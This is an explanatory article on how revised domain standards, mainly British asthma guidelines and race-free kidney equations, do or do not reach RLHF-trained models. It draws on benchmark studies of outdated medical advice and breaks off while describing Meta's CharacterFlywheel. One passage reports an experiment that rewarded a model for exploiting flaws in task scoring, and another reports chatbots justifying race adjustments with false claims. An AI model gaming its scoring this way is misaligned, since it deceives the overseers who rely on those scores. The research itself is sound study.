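# Updating reward models and trained policies when domain standards are revised

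## How a standard enters a trained model, and why changing the reward does not by itself change the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model to follow a standard, meaning a field's written or agreed rules for what counts as a good answer. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. In medicine, law and engineering, the standard often belongs to an outside body that revises it on its own timetable. A revision changes which answers count as good, but the trained model keeps answering as before until someone retrains it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, notes that ordinary RLHF assumes a single pass over a fixed set of preferences, and that repeating the whole pipeline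 becomes impractical when regulations or norms change. No established method fully updates a model to match a revised standard at low expense.

British guidelines for treating asthma changed in November 2024. Seven years earlier NICE (2017), the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, had advised doctors to offer newly diagnosed adults a short-acting beta2 agonist (SABA), the blue inhaler that relieves symptoms quickly. Doctors could consider giving it alone to people with infrequent, short-lived wheeze and normal lung function. NICE then wrote a replacement with the British Thoracic Society (BTS) and the Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network (SIGN). BTS/NICE/SIGN (2024) recommend that people aged 12 and over start on a combination inhaler, taken as needed, that contains a low dose of inhaled corticosteroid (ICS) and formoterol, a fast-acting airway opener. They also tell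 doctors not to prescribe a SABA without an ICS to patients of any age. The main reason, according to *Initial management of newly diagnosed asthma in people aged 12 and over* (BTS/NICE/SIGN, 2024), was that patients on the combination inhaler had fewer severe attacks than patients on either of the older regimens.

The revision changed some of the advice and kept the rest. A child of eight with newly diagnosed asthma should still get a SABA, alongside a regular low dose of ICS. A 14-year-old, whom NICE had grouped with the children, now falls under the adult advice. In 2017 NICE preferred regular daily ICS to ICS taken "when required", but as-needed use is now the first choice for most new adult patients. If a developer simply taught a model to advise against SABAs, it would give the wrong advice for children.

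### From guideline to policy

Suppose a developer had trained a model for family doctors in 2023, with the 2017 guideline as its standard. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) describe the usual training sequence in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. A pretrained model first learns to imitate demonstrations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The developer then samples pairs of answers from it, asks people to choose between them, fits a reward model to their choices, and uses that reward model to train the language model further. Researchers call the language model in this last stage the policy.

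The standard enters mainly through preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the instructions that buyers and data vendors agree on before labelling starts, which set out priorities and corner cases. It gives six weeks and about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract. When the standard is revised, those instructions have to change first, or the new labels will repeat the old advice. Labellers' own habits also affect the labels. NICE's *'I no longer feel asthmatic'*, a press release from May 2026, reports that people using combination inhalers in England had only just come to outnumber those relying on the blue inhaler alone. A practising doctor labelling answers in 2025 might well have preferred the one that recommended the old treatment.

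The existing labels need sorting, and many of them can stay. If a pair compares a SABA alone with an as-needed combination inhaler for a newly diagnosed adult, the label has to flip. If the chosen answer gives an eight-year-old regular ICS plus a SABA, the label can probably stay. Pairs in which both answers recommend a SABA alone, but one explains it better, are harder to sort. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Such a pair can still teach a reward model something about clear explanation, but the chosen answer would be a bad example for a model to imitate.

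The reward model turns these labels into scores. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

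Lambert stresses that only differences in score matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and whatever two answers share, such as a recommendation of the same inhaler, has little effect on the comparison. The pair with two wrong answers therefore does little harm at this step.

Adding new labels to an old dataset may not be enough, because minimising the loss fits the reward model to the proportion of labels on each side. If 9,000 labels favour the SABA in some comparison and 1,000 newer ones favour the combination inhaler, the best-fitting reward model predicts a 90% preference for the SABA and scores it log 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. The new labels weaken the old advice but don't reverse it. The developer has to relabel the outdated pairs, remove them or reduce their weight, then retrain the reward model and check which answer it now ranks first.

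In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most RLHF systems add a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which it started. The goal is then to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

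Lambert derives the best possible policy in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Up to a constant, that is the KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted reference model, in which each answer's probability has been multiplied by exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. So the optimum is

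π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) there to make the probabilities sum to one. For any two answers, the odds under the trained policy equal the odds under the reference model multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap over β. The reward does not replace what the reference model would have answered. It reweights it.

After training, the policy answers questions without the reward model, so correcting or even deleting the reward model does not change the policy's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. As *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) explains, it trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so correcting a label afterwards does not change the policy either.

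Trained policies also generate training data. Developers use the best-scoring answers to fine-tune the next model, train smaller models on them, and sample new preference pairs from the current model. Lambert calls these pairs on-policy, in the loose sense that they come from the current family of models, and considers them important for good results. Any of these routes can reintroduce an outdated recommendation after the developer has corrected the labels and the reward model. Stored answers therefore need the same screening as stored labels. If a language model does the labelling, its instructions also need to include the new guideline.

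### The arithmetic of a reversed reward

The formula for the optimum allows a small calculation with two possible answers. The numbers below come from the formula, not from a trained model, and real policies choose among far more answers.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, the old one (a SABA alone) and the new one (the combination inhaler). Suppose also that β = 1, the reference model gives both answers equal probability, and the old reward favours the old answer by 4. The odds of the old answer are then e^4, or about 54.6 to 1, so the trained policy gives it 98.2% of the time. When the guideline changes, the developer corrects the reward model so that it favours the new answer by 4.

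One option is to rerun the reinforcement learning from the earlier starting model with the corrected reward. The old answer then has odds of 1 to 54.6 and appears in 1.8% of answers. A rerun means paying for the training again, so a developer may prefer to continue training the existing policy. Lambert notes that the reference model in the KL penalty can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. If the reference model is the trained policy itself, the old answer starts with odds of 54.6 to 1, and the corrected reward divides them by 54.6. The odds become even, so half of all answers still recommend the blue inhaler.

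| Reward in the second round of training | Old answer's share, anchored to the original reference model | Old answer's share, anchored to the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the new answer by 4 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Neutral between the two | 50% | 98.2% |
| Still favours the old answer by 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% |

More training would not improve on the 50%, because it is the optimum. Moving all the way to the rerun's result would give an average reward of 3.93 and a KL penalty of 3.86, for a net score of 0.07, the same as if the policy had not moved. Stopping at 50% gives a net score of 0.67. For the trained policy to reach the rerun's 1.8%, the corrected reward would have to favour the new answer by 8.

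The neutral row matters in practice because a cautious developer might remove the outdated labels without collecting new ones. The reward model would then score the inhalers equally, and continued training would not push the policy away from 98.2%, whereas rewarding the replacement would.

Assuming equal odds in the reference model is also generous, because the supervised fine-tuning demonstrations and the pretraining text may have contained the 2017 advice. If the reference model favours the old answer by 9 to 1, that answer still appears about 14% of the time after a rerun with the corrected reward. If the reference model gives the new answer zero probability, the retrained model will never produce it, since zero multiplied by any exponential is zero. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes this as the optimum staying inside the reference model's support. For a drug that came to market after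 pretraining, the reference model may produce almost no correct answers for the new reward to reinforce.

Knowing the optimum also doesn't tell us how fast training will reach it. Methods such as GRPO sample several answers to one prompt and score each against the group average. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a close relative, in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the other answers in its group. If a group has seven old answers with equal scores and one new answer that scores 4 points higher, the new answer gets an advantage of 4 and each old answer gets −0.57, so the update favors the new answer. But if all eight answers are old and score equally, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about inhalers from that group.

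When training starts from the trained policy, which gives the new answer a probability of 1.8%, a group of eight answers has about a 13.5% chance (1 − 0.982^8) of containing the new one. The other groups, about 86 in every hundred, carry no signal about the revision. Training on them may instead reinforce small differences in wording, because a learned reward model rarely gives two differently worded answers exactly the same score. If the old training had reduced the new answer's probability to 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 would contain it. The new answer is also scarce in fresh preference data. If a developer samples pairs from the policy that gives the old answer 98.2% of the time, only about 3.5% of them would compare the old answer with the new one, so someone has to write the missing answers or prompt a model to produce them.

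Without the KL penalty (β = 0), the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, and the reference model has no effect on that optimum. Lambert's recent examples of training this way are GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. The sampling limit still applies without the penalty, and a neutral reward still doesn't push the model in either direction. Lambert also links the trend to tasks that can be checked mechanically, such as by running code, because these checks are less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. Advice on asthma has no such check, so a developer who dropped the penalty there would be relying heavily on the reward model.

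A middle course is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model. The developer trains until the policy settles, makes that policy the new reference, and trains again. Each round divides the old answer's odds by 54.6, so its share goes from 98.2% to 50%, then to 1.8%, then to about 0.03%. In general, n rounds at a given β have the same optimum as one round at β/n, so resets weaken the penalty on every change, including changes caused by the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly scores long answers 1 point higher, one round multiplies their odds by 2.7 and three rounds multiply them by 20.

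Continued training can also keep the original reference model as its anchor. It then has the same optimum as a rerun, 1.8%, but it starts farther from that optimum and has to overcome the sampling problem to reach it.

### Forgetting, and failing to forget

Most research on updating trained models focuses on catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new makes a model lose earlier learning that was still wanted. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained a model to navigate by compass directions and then tested it with directions such as left and right. Supervised fine-tuning cut its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. In the asthma example, a model updated for adults would also forget the correct regimen for an eight-year-old.

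Outdated behaviour is the opposite failure: conduct that fitted the old standard or reward and continues after somebody has corrected either one. Remedies for one failure can easily worsen the other. Lambert also reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that how much a model forgets closely tracks its KL divergence from its starting point (R² = 0.96). They also found that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced, tends to find solutions close to the start even with no penalty. Staying close should help preserve the advice on the children's regimen but probably makes it harder to remove the advice on the blue inhaler, though the experiments measured the loss of old skills and not the survival of old advice.

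*Beyond Static Models* proposes a general objective for continual alignment that has the same tension. It adds a term to the current preference loss to keep the model close to its earlier policies. Applied evenly, this term protects outdated advice as well as valid advice, as the 50% in the arithmetic shows. Methods for reducing forgetting help with a revision only if there is a way to specify which earlier behaviour to protect.

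*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) separates the prompts a correction should affect from all others. It uses two phases to correct responses that users found unsatisfactory. The first reduces the influence of the training data that led the reward model to score those responses highly. The second fine-tunes the policy on the affected prompts with the corrected reward, while limiting how much the policy can change on all others. The second phase is needed because correcting the reward model leaves the policy unchanged, and it focuses on the affected prompts because the correction may have made the reward model worse elsewhere. For a clinical revision, the hard part would be deciding which prompts are affected. Whether the revision applies to a question about "my son's new inhaler" depends on the boy's age, which the question may not mention.

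Real training is also more complicated than a two-answer formula, because all prompts share the same network weights. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports experiments that first trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to prefer six kinds of cheese and American options, then continued reinforcement learning with rewards for something else, either complying with requests or exploiting flaws in how tasks were scored. The preference for cheese mostly survived, while the preference for America eroded. A reward that ignores an old habit may therefore leave it intact, as in the neutral row of the table, or may weaken it unintentionally. A developer who needs to remove a particular recommendation can't rely on such a reward to do it.

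### Two ways a reward model becomes inaccurate

After a standard is revised, a reward model may still predict its original labels perfectly on the kind of answers it saw in training, but those labels no longer match the standard. A more widely studied problem can occur even when the standard stays the same. During reinforcement learning, the policy begins to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning more than doubled the average length of a model's answers, so a reward model trained on short answers had to judge long ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two problems separately. It suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that change over time, and recommends repeated data collection and adversarial prompts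 for unusual outputs from the policy.

The KL penalty keeps the reward model's errors small by keeping the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, but it does not correct outdated labels. *Controllable AI* (2026) makes the more general point that the penalty limits drift but does not repair a stale or exploitable reward.

Confusing a drifting policy with an outdated standard can do damage, because some remedies for the first would entrench the second. Lang and colleagues retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs without any new human labels. In one version, they sample ten answers to a prompt, group those with the same meaning, and treat an answer from the largest group as the preferred one. On ordinary instructions, people preferred the resulting model's answers to a fixed comparison model's 57.4% of the time, against 55.1% for standard reinforcement learning.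 After a guideline revision, however, the largest group would still be the one recommending the blue inhaler. Huang and colleagues also update the reward model as the policy changes, building each training pair from the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. This improves results on dialogue and summarisation, but it also uses no new labels, so a new guideline has no way to reach the reward model.

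Tests for the two problems also differ. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checks for drift by comparing the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that the policy produced during a training run. Its method had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. However, an outdated reward model will score very well on this check if the key still contains the 2017 treatment. Testing for a revision therefore requires rewriting the key first, then scoring old and new answers against it.

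In practice a developer will probably meet both problems, one after the other. Once the corrected reward starts to work, the policy writes more answers about combination inhalers, for which the reward model has relatively few training examples. When the new guideline came out, only certain budesonide/formoterol inhalers were licensed for as-needed use in mild asthma, and the supporting evidence came from dry powder devices. A reward model that has learned to favour combination inhalers from a few hundred flipped labels may score the wrong device as highly as the right one, in which case the reward will not train the policy to prefer the right one until somebody labels the policy's new answers too.

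## Revised clinical guidelines: do models give up the old recommendation?

Guideline publishers date each version of their advice, so researchers can check whether a model follows the old version or the new one. Such tests have found two failures: a model answering from memory gives a recommendation that the guideline has since dropped, or a model given the new guideline in its prompt uses only part of it. The second failure matters to any developer who hopes to supply the revised standard in the prompt instead of retraining.

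### Old recommendations in the weights

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical research and updates many of them as new trials appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed on 512 of them. In 2011, for example, the reviewers wanted larger trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk. The researchers asked eight models the 512 questions, with "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" as the possible answers. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32.0% and 40.6% of the time.

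Those figures are weaker evidence that models keep old recommendations than they appear, because a model picking at random among three verdicts would choose the outdated one a third of the time. The models also scored poorly against the latest verdicts, so many of them had probably learned little about either the old or the new ones. Some individual answers are stronger evidence. Mistral 24B endorsed probiotics for preventing a serious bowel disease in very premature babies and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. In its 2023 update, Cochrane instead called for more trials.

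*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two distractors together 2.9%. The small model Llama-3.2-3B chose the outdated one 27.1% of the time and the distractors 15.6%. When these models are wrong, they choose the old advice more often than the distractors, but a recommendation that doctors once followed may simply be more believable than a distractor made up by a language model.

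Guan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy declines gradually for newer guidelines, starting well before its training data ends, rather than dropping sharply at that date. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. Vladika and colleagues found the same pattern in the public training data of the model OLMo 2, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews occur more often than those of recent ones. Any resulting preference for the old answer would carry over into a rerun of the reinforcement learning.

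Models also make errors about when a recommendation applied. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 37.7% when Guan and colleagues asked for the advice in the earlier guideline, naming its year. They then asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new statement in each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did this for under 4% of the revisions tested, and for 78% they fluctuated without a coherent pattern. Someone reviewing a treatment decision from 2022 needs the 2022 standard, so an update that overwrote the old advice would remove information that is still useful.

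### A withdrawn adjustment that researchers can measure

Kidney function allows a more exact test because the outdated advice is a number. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Two widely used American equations also raised the estimate for Black patients, by 21.2% in the older one (MDRD) and by 15.9% in its 2009 successor (CKD-EPI), according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. Mensah (2026) explains in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that race is a social category, not a biological variable, and that the adjustment artificially raised the results. Under the 2009 equation, the adjustment would have turned an estimate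 of 55 into about 64, on the healthy side of the threshold of 60 that doctors use in diagnosing chronic kidney disease.

Two years after the task force's recommendation, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked commercial chatbots how to calculate the estimate. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both sometimes used race, even when the question had not mentioned it, and some answers justified this with false claims about muscle mass. The team asked each question five times because the same question could get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

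Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the adjustment without asking about it. They simulated 20,000 patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (White or Black), and had three models estimate each patient's kidney function. The CKD-EPI equation multiplies its terms together, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum that ordinary linear regression can fit:

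log(estimate) = terms for creatinine, age and sex + log(ε) × Black

Here "Black" is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White one, and ε is the factor by which the model raises the estimate for Black patients. A model that had dropped the adjustment would have an ε of 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close, at 1.008. GPT-4 had 1.153, nearly the 1.159 of the 2009 equation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.227, higher than either of the old equations. GPT-4 reproduced the withdrawn adjustment more accurately than it reproduced the rest of the formula. Its estimates averaged 111.7, while the 2009 equation gives an average of 97.4 for the same patients. These are older models, and newer ones may do better, but the same method could test them.

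Test materials can also preserve the race adjustment. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) lists the formulas behind a benchmark of medical calculators, and one of them is still the MDRD equation with its race coefficient of 1.212. Rewarding a model for matching that benchmark's answers would train it to apply the coefficient.

### Fine-tuning on the new guideline

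The most direct remedy is to train the model on the new recommendation. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tried this in *FineTuneBench* with the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google. They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and wrote a direct question and a short patient case about each. For each model, they excluded the questions it already answered correctly, trained it on 50 of the rest, and tested it on both the direct questions and the matching cases.

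| Model | Direct questions used in training | Patient cases on the same changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

One of the changes raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 in adults without other conditions. After training, GPT-4o correctly gave 75 as the threshold, but when a question described a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. A developer who only asked the model to state the rule would conclude that the update had worked, even though the model still applied the old threshold in this case.

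Wu and colleagues also tried to teach the models new names for functions in a programming library, but the OpenAI models used the new names correctly in only about 10% of coding tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical updates are easier because the new recommendation is often already among the model's possible answers, so training only has to make it more likely, whereas a renamed function is entirely new to the model. The formula for the optimal policy implies the same difference for reinforcement learning.

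These models date from 2024, and the team used supervised fine-tuning with the vendors' default settings, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would have done. *MedGUIDE* (2025) found similar limits with cancer guidelines. It trained several models on 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and most improved only slightly at applying them to patients. The exception was Meditron-7B, which nearly doubled its low initial score. Both results suggest that new preference pairs should cover varied patients, including some just on either side of a changed threshold, rather than only restate the rule.

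### Supplying the new guideline in the prompt

Putting the current guideline in the prompt avoids retraining, and a developer can replace the text on the day of a revision. Vladika and colleagues raised the scores of five models by 3 to 16 points by adding just the abstract of the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each question. Guan and colleagues got mixed results from search tools. One tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. Wu and colleagues say that putting text in the prompt also becomes expensive as the amount of text and the number of queries grow.

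Search adds errors, so a fair test of whether a model can use a new guideline should give it the right passage. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this with the ChronoEvo benchmark in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They started from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled and kept only pairs in which the later document directly revised the earlier one. GPT-5 compared the full texts and proposed 1,849 changed recommendations, then separately checked each against both documents. The 1,709 that passed this check come from 275 guideline lineages, each a series of versions of one guideline, and fall into 12 kinds.

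| Kind of change | Revisions | What the new guideline does |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 541 | Makes a recommendation the old one lacked |
| Diagnostic | 177 | Changes criteria, tests or diagnostic strategy |
| Procedural | 164 | Changes when or how to carry out a procedure |
| Dose or schedule | 152 | Changes the amount, frequency, duration or timing |
| Strength or certainty | 149 | Makes similar advice firmer or more tentative |
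| Threshold | 116 | Moves a cut-off for a decision |
| Population expansion | 104 | Applies the advice to more people |
| Monitoring | 76 | Changes follow-up or surveillance |
| Removal | 75 | Withdraws advice without replacing it |
| Replacement | 73 | Substitutes different advice on the same point |
| Population restriction | 65 | Applies the advice to fewer people |
| Other | 17 | Makes some other substantive change |

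ChronoEvo tests models under three conditions. The closed-book condition provides only the clinical topic, so the model has to give current advice from memory. The prior-only condition adds the old recommendation and its year. The full-evidence condition provides the old recommendation, supporting passages from the new guideline, and an instruction to update the advice. The main article reports scores only for full evidence. Without scores for the other two conditions, readers cannot tell how much the new passages helped, or whether a model that failed with them would have answered correctly from memory.

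GPT-5 then scored the answers on three main measures. An answer showed recognition if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change, and was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It achieved full incorporation only if it included every clinically important part of the revision, such as the eligible patients, the dose and the strength of the advice. GPT-5 also recorded whether an answer kept superseded advice or combined incompatible parts of the two versions.

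### One revision, three answers

A revised Spanish guideline on rectal cancer, an example from Guan and colleagues' data, shows how these measures differ. Some patients have no detectable tumour left after the treatment that precedes surgery, which doctors call a clinical complete response. The 2021 version did not formally recommend skipping surgery and monitoring these patients instead, an approach known as watch-and-wait. It reserved this approach for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version advised doctors to present it as an option to anyone with a well-documented complete response, because cancer outcomes were comparable to those after surgery. The three answers that follow are invented.

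A complete answer would be that the doctor should offer watch-and-wait alongside surgery to patients with a well-documented complete response, since the outcomes are comparable. A partial answer might be that watch-and-wait is now an option for patients who have responded well to treatment. This reflects the change, but "responded well" could include a patient who still has a tumour, for whom the advice might be dangerous. A mixed answer might combine the new reason with the old restriction, for example that doctors should offer watch-and-wait within clinical trials because its outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

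All three answers would probably count as recognising the revision, and all three would beat a plain statement of the 2021 advice in a preference pair. A reward model trained only on comparisons between new and old advice could therefore learn to favour any approving mention of watch-and-wait. Training it to recognise the conditions would require labelled pairs that compare the complete answer with the partial and mixed ones.

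### How much of the revision gets through

Zeng and colleagues analysed Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in detail. When the prompt included the new evidence, the model recognised 90.8% of the revisions and was clinically correct on 80.2%, but fully incorporated only 58.5%. Thirteen other models showed the same pattern.

| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation | Gap between recognition and full incorporation (points) |
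|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |

Larger models generally did better on all three measures, but within a model family the gap barely narrowed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 4.7 points higher on full incorporation than the 4-billion-parameter version, but its gap was only 1.5 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Mistral family, the gap grew slightly with size. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, left out or distorted something important in more than a fifth of its answers.

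Some of the gap, though, is due to how strict full incorporation is as a measure. A response fails if it misses even one component, and the odds of success fall as the new recommendation gets longer. The prompts also included only supporting passages, not the final wording of the new recommendation, so they may have lacked some of the missing details.

Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept superseded advice, and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations. These groups can overlap. Most of the incomplete answers left out part of the new recommendation without keeping the old one. These omissions need a different correction, because a reward that penalises the old advice would not fix an answer that only leaves out a dose.

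Qwen3-4B handled some kinds of revision worse than others. It recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1% of them, compared with 72.0% of removals. The differences across all 12 kinds could still be chance (P = 0.068), and there were only 73 replacements. The evidence is stronger for retained old advice, which appeared in 10.7% of answers about changes in strength or certainty, 10.6% for population expansions and 9.2% for restrictions. The figure for additions was 3.0%, but an addition usually leaves no old advice to keep. The other figures suggest that a model is most likely to keep outdated advice when a revision changes its scope or strength and leaves the rest in place. Much of the British asthma revision was of this kind.

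Zeng and colleagues also instructed Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over conflicting older advice. Retained outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, mixed answers fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation barely changed (58.5% to 59.3%). The instruction takes little effort to add, so developers who supply guidelines in the prompt might as well include it, but it won't restore missing conditions.

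### Can a language model score these answers?

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and scored the answers, so an error in how it reads guidelines could affect all three steps. As a check, two doctors assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's scores, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found recognition in 92.3%, clinical correctness in 79.3% and full incorporation in 52.0%. GPT-5 was more lenient, finding full incorporation in 57.3% of the same answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rescored all 1,709 answers and found a gap of 31.4 points, close to GPT-5's 32.3, though two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

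Of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate the revision, the doctors judged 61 clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable. They judged only one of the 156 complete answers wrong. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the sample deliberately included extra cases of the harder kinds of revision, and the doctors were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon judging guidelines from across medicine. Even so, a developer who relied on a language model to judge answers, or to grade them against the guideline during training, would have accepted some that these doctors considered incomplete.

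### Is reward training to blame?

These studies can't show which stage of training leads a model to keep or drop an old recommendation, because they test finished models, whose answers reflect pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and usually some form of preference training. Omiye and colleagues thought that human feedback might have corrected some of the chatbots' answers about race, but the companies had not disclosed enough about their training to tell. In ChronoEvo, the old recommendation is also in the prompt, so a model that repeats it may be copying the prompt rather than recalling it from its weights.

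A direct experiment would ask one model the same guideline questions at three stages: before reinforcement learning, after training on a reward based on the old guideline, and after an update with the corrected reward. If the old answer became more common after training on the old reward and stayed common after the update, the old reward would be the likely cause. If the old answer was already common before reinforcement learning, the developer would need to examine the pretraining text and the demonstrations. ChronoEvo would suit this experiment because Zeng and colleagues split its revisions into 1,367 for training, 171 for development and 171 for testing, with no guideline lineage in more than one group.

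### When issuing bodies disagree

All of these tests assume a single current recommendation, but there isn't one for estimating kidney function. In 2012 KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, recommended the 2009 CKD-EPI equation unless another was more accurate. Its 2024 update instead encourages each region to use whichever validated equation fits its population best. *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation* attributes this change partly to the American adoption of the race-free 2021 equation, and examines a Northern European health system's possible move to the EKFC equation, which a European consortium developed. Deciding to drop the race adjustment therefore doesn't determine which equation to use instead.

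The choice of equation affects some patients' diagnoses. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the 2009 and 2021 American equations in adults living in Amsterdam. Switching to the 2021 version increased the number of African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants classified as having chronic kidney disease and reduced the number among participants of non-African descent. The two versions agreed on whether a person had the disease in about 99% of cases, so a model that used the wrong one would usually give the same diagnosis, and a test on typical patients would probably miss the mistake.

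Disagreement of this kind causes problems in preference data. Suppose 60% of the labels come from American doctors who prefer the 2021 equation, 40% come from European doctors who prefer another, and the prompts don't mention a country. A reward model that fits those proportions scores the American answer higher by log 1.5, or about 0.4 points. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that favours neither equation, the trained policy recommends the American one 60% of the time, wherever the user lives. At β = 0.1 the odds rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy recommends the American equation 98% of the time even though only 60% of the labels favour it. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not help, because the prompt has to include the country or the model has to learn to ask for it.

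Supplying the guideline with the question handles this better, since a hospital can provide its own region's version. Someone still has to choose the right document, a step ChronoEvo leaves out, and knowing the country may not be enough. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* notes that an older formula, Cockcroft-Gault, is still used for drug dosing even though the American task force recommends the 2021 equation for estimating kidney function. Labeling Cockcroft-Gault as outdated in the United States would therefore be right for diagnosis but could be wrong for prescribing.

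## Meta's chat models: a reward model refreshed over fifteen generations

Meta, whose apps let people create AI characters and chat with them, has probably published the most detailed record of how a reward model behaves when its developer keeps updating it. Tests of finished medical models can't show this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of the model behind Meta's characters, released between March 2024 and March 2025. Seven came before or around the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed at intervals of 19 to 41 days.

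Meta's target was engagement, meaning how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. No outside body wrote or revised a standard for the answers.

### One turn of the cycle

Each cycle starts with conversations from the model Meta has just deployed. The team filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then read the character's description and the conversation so far, and choose the more engaging of two replies. Some work from logged conversations, which Nie and colleagues call static data. Others chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it arrives, which produces interactive data.

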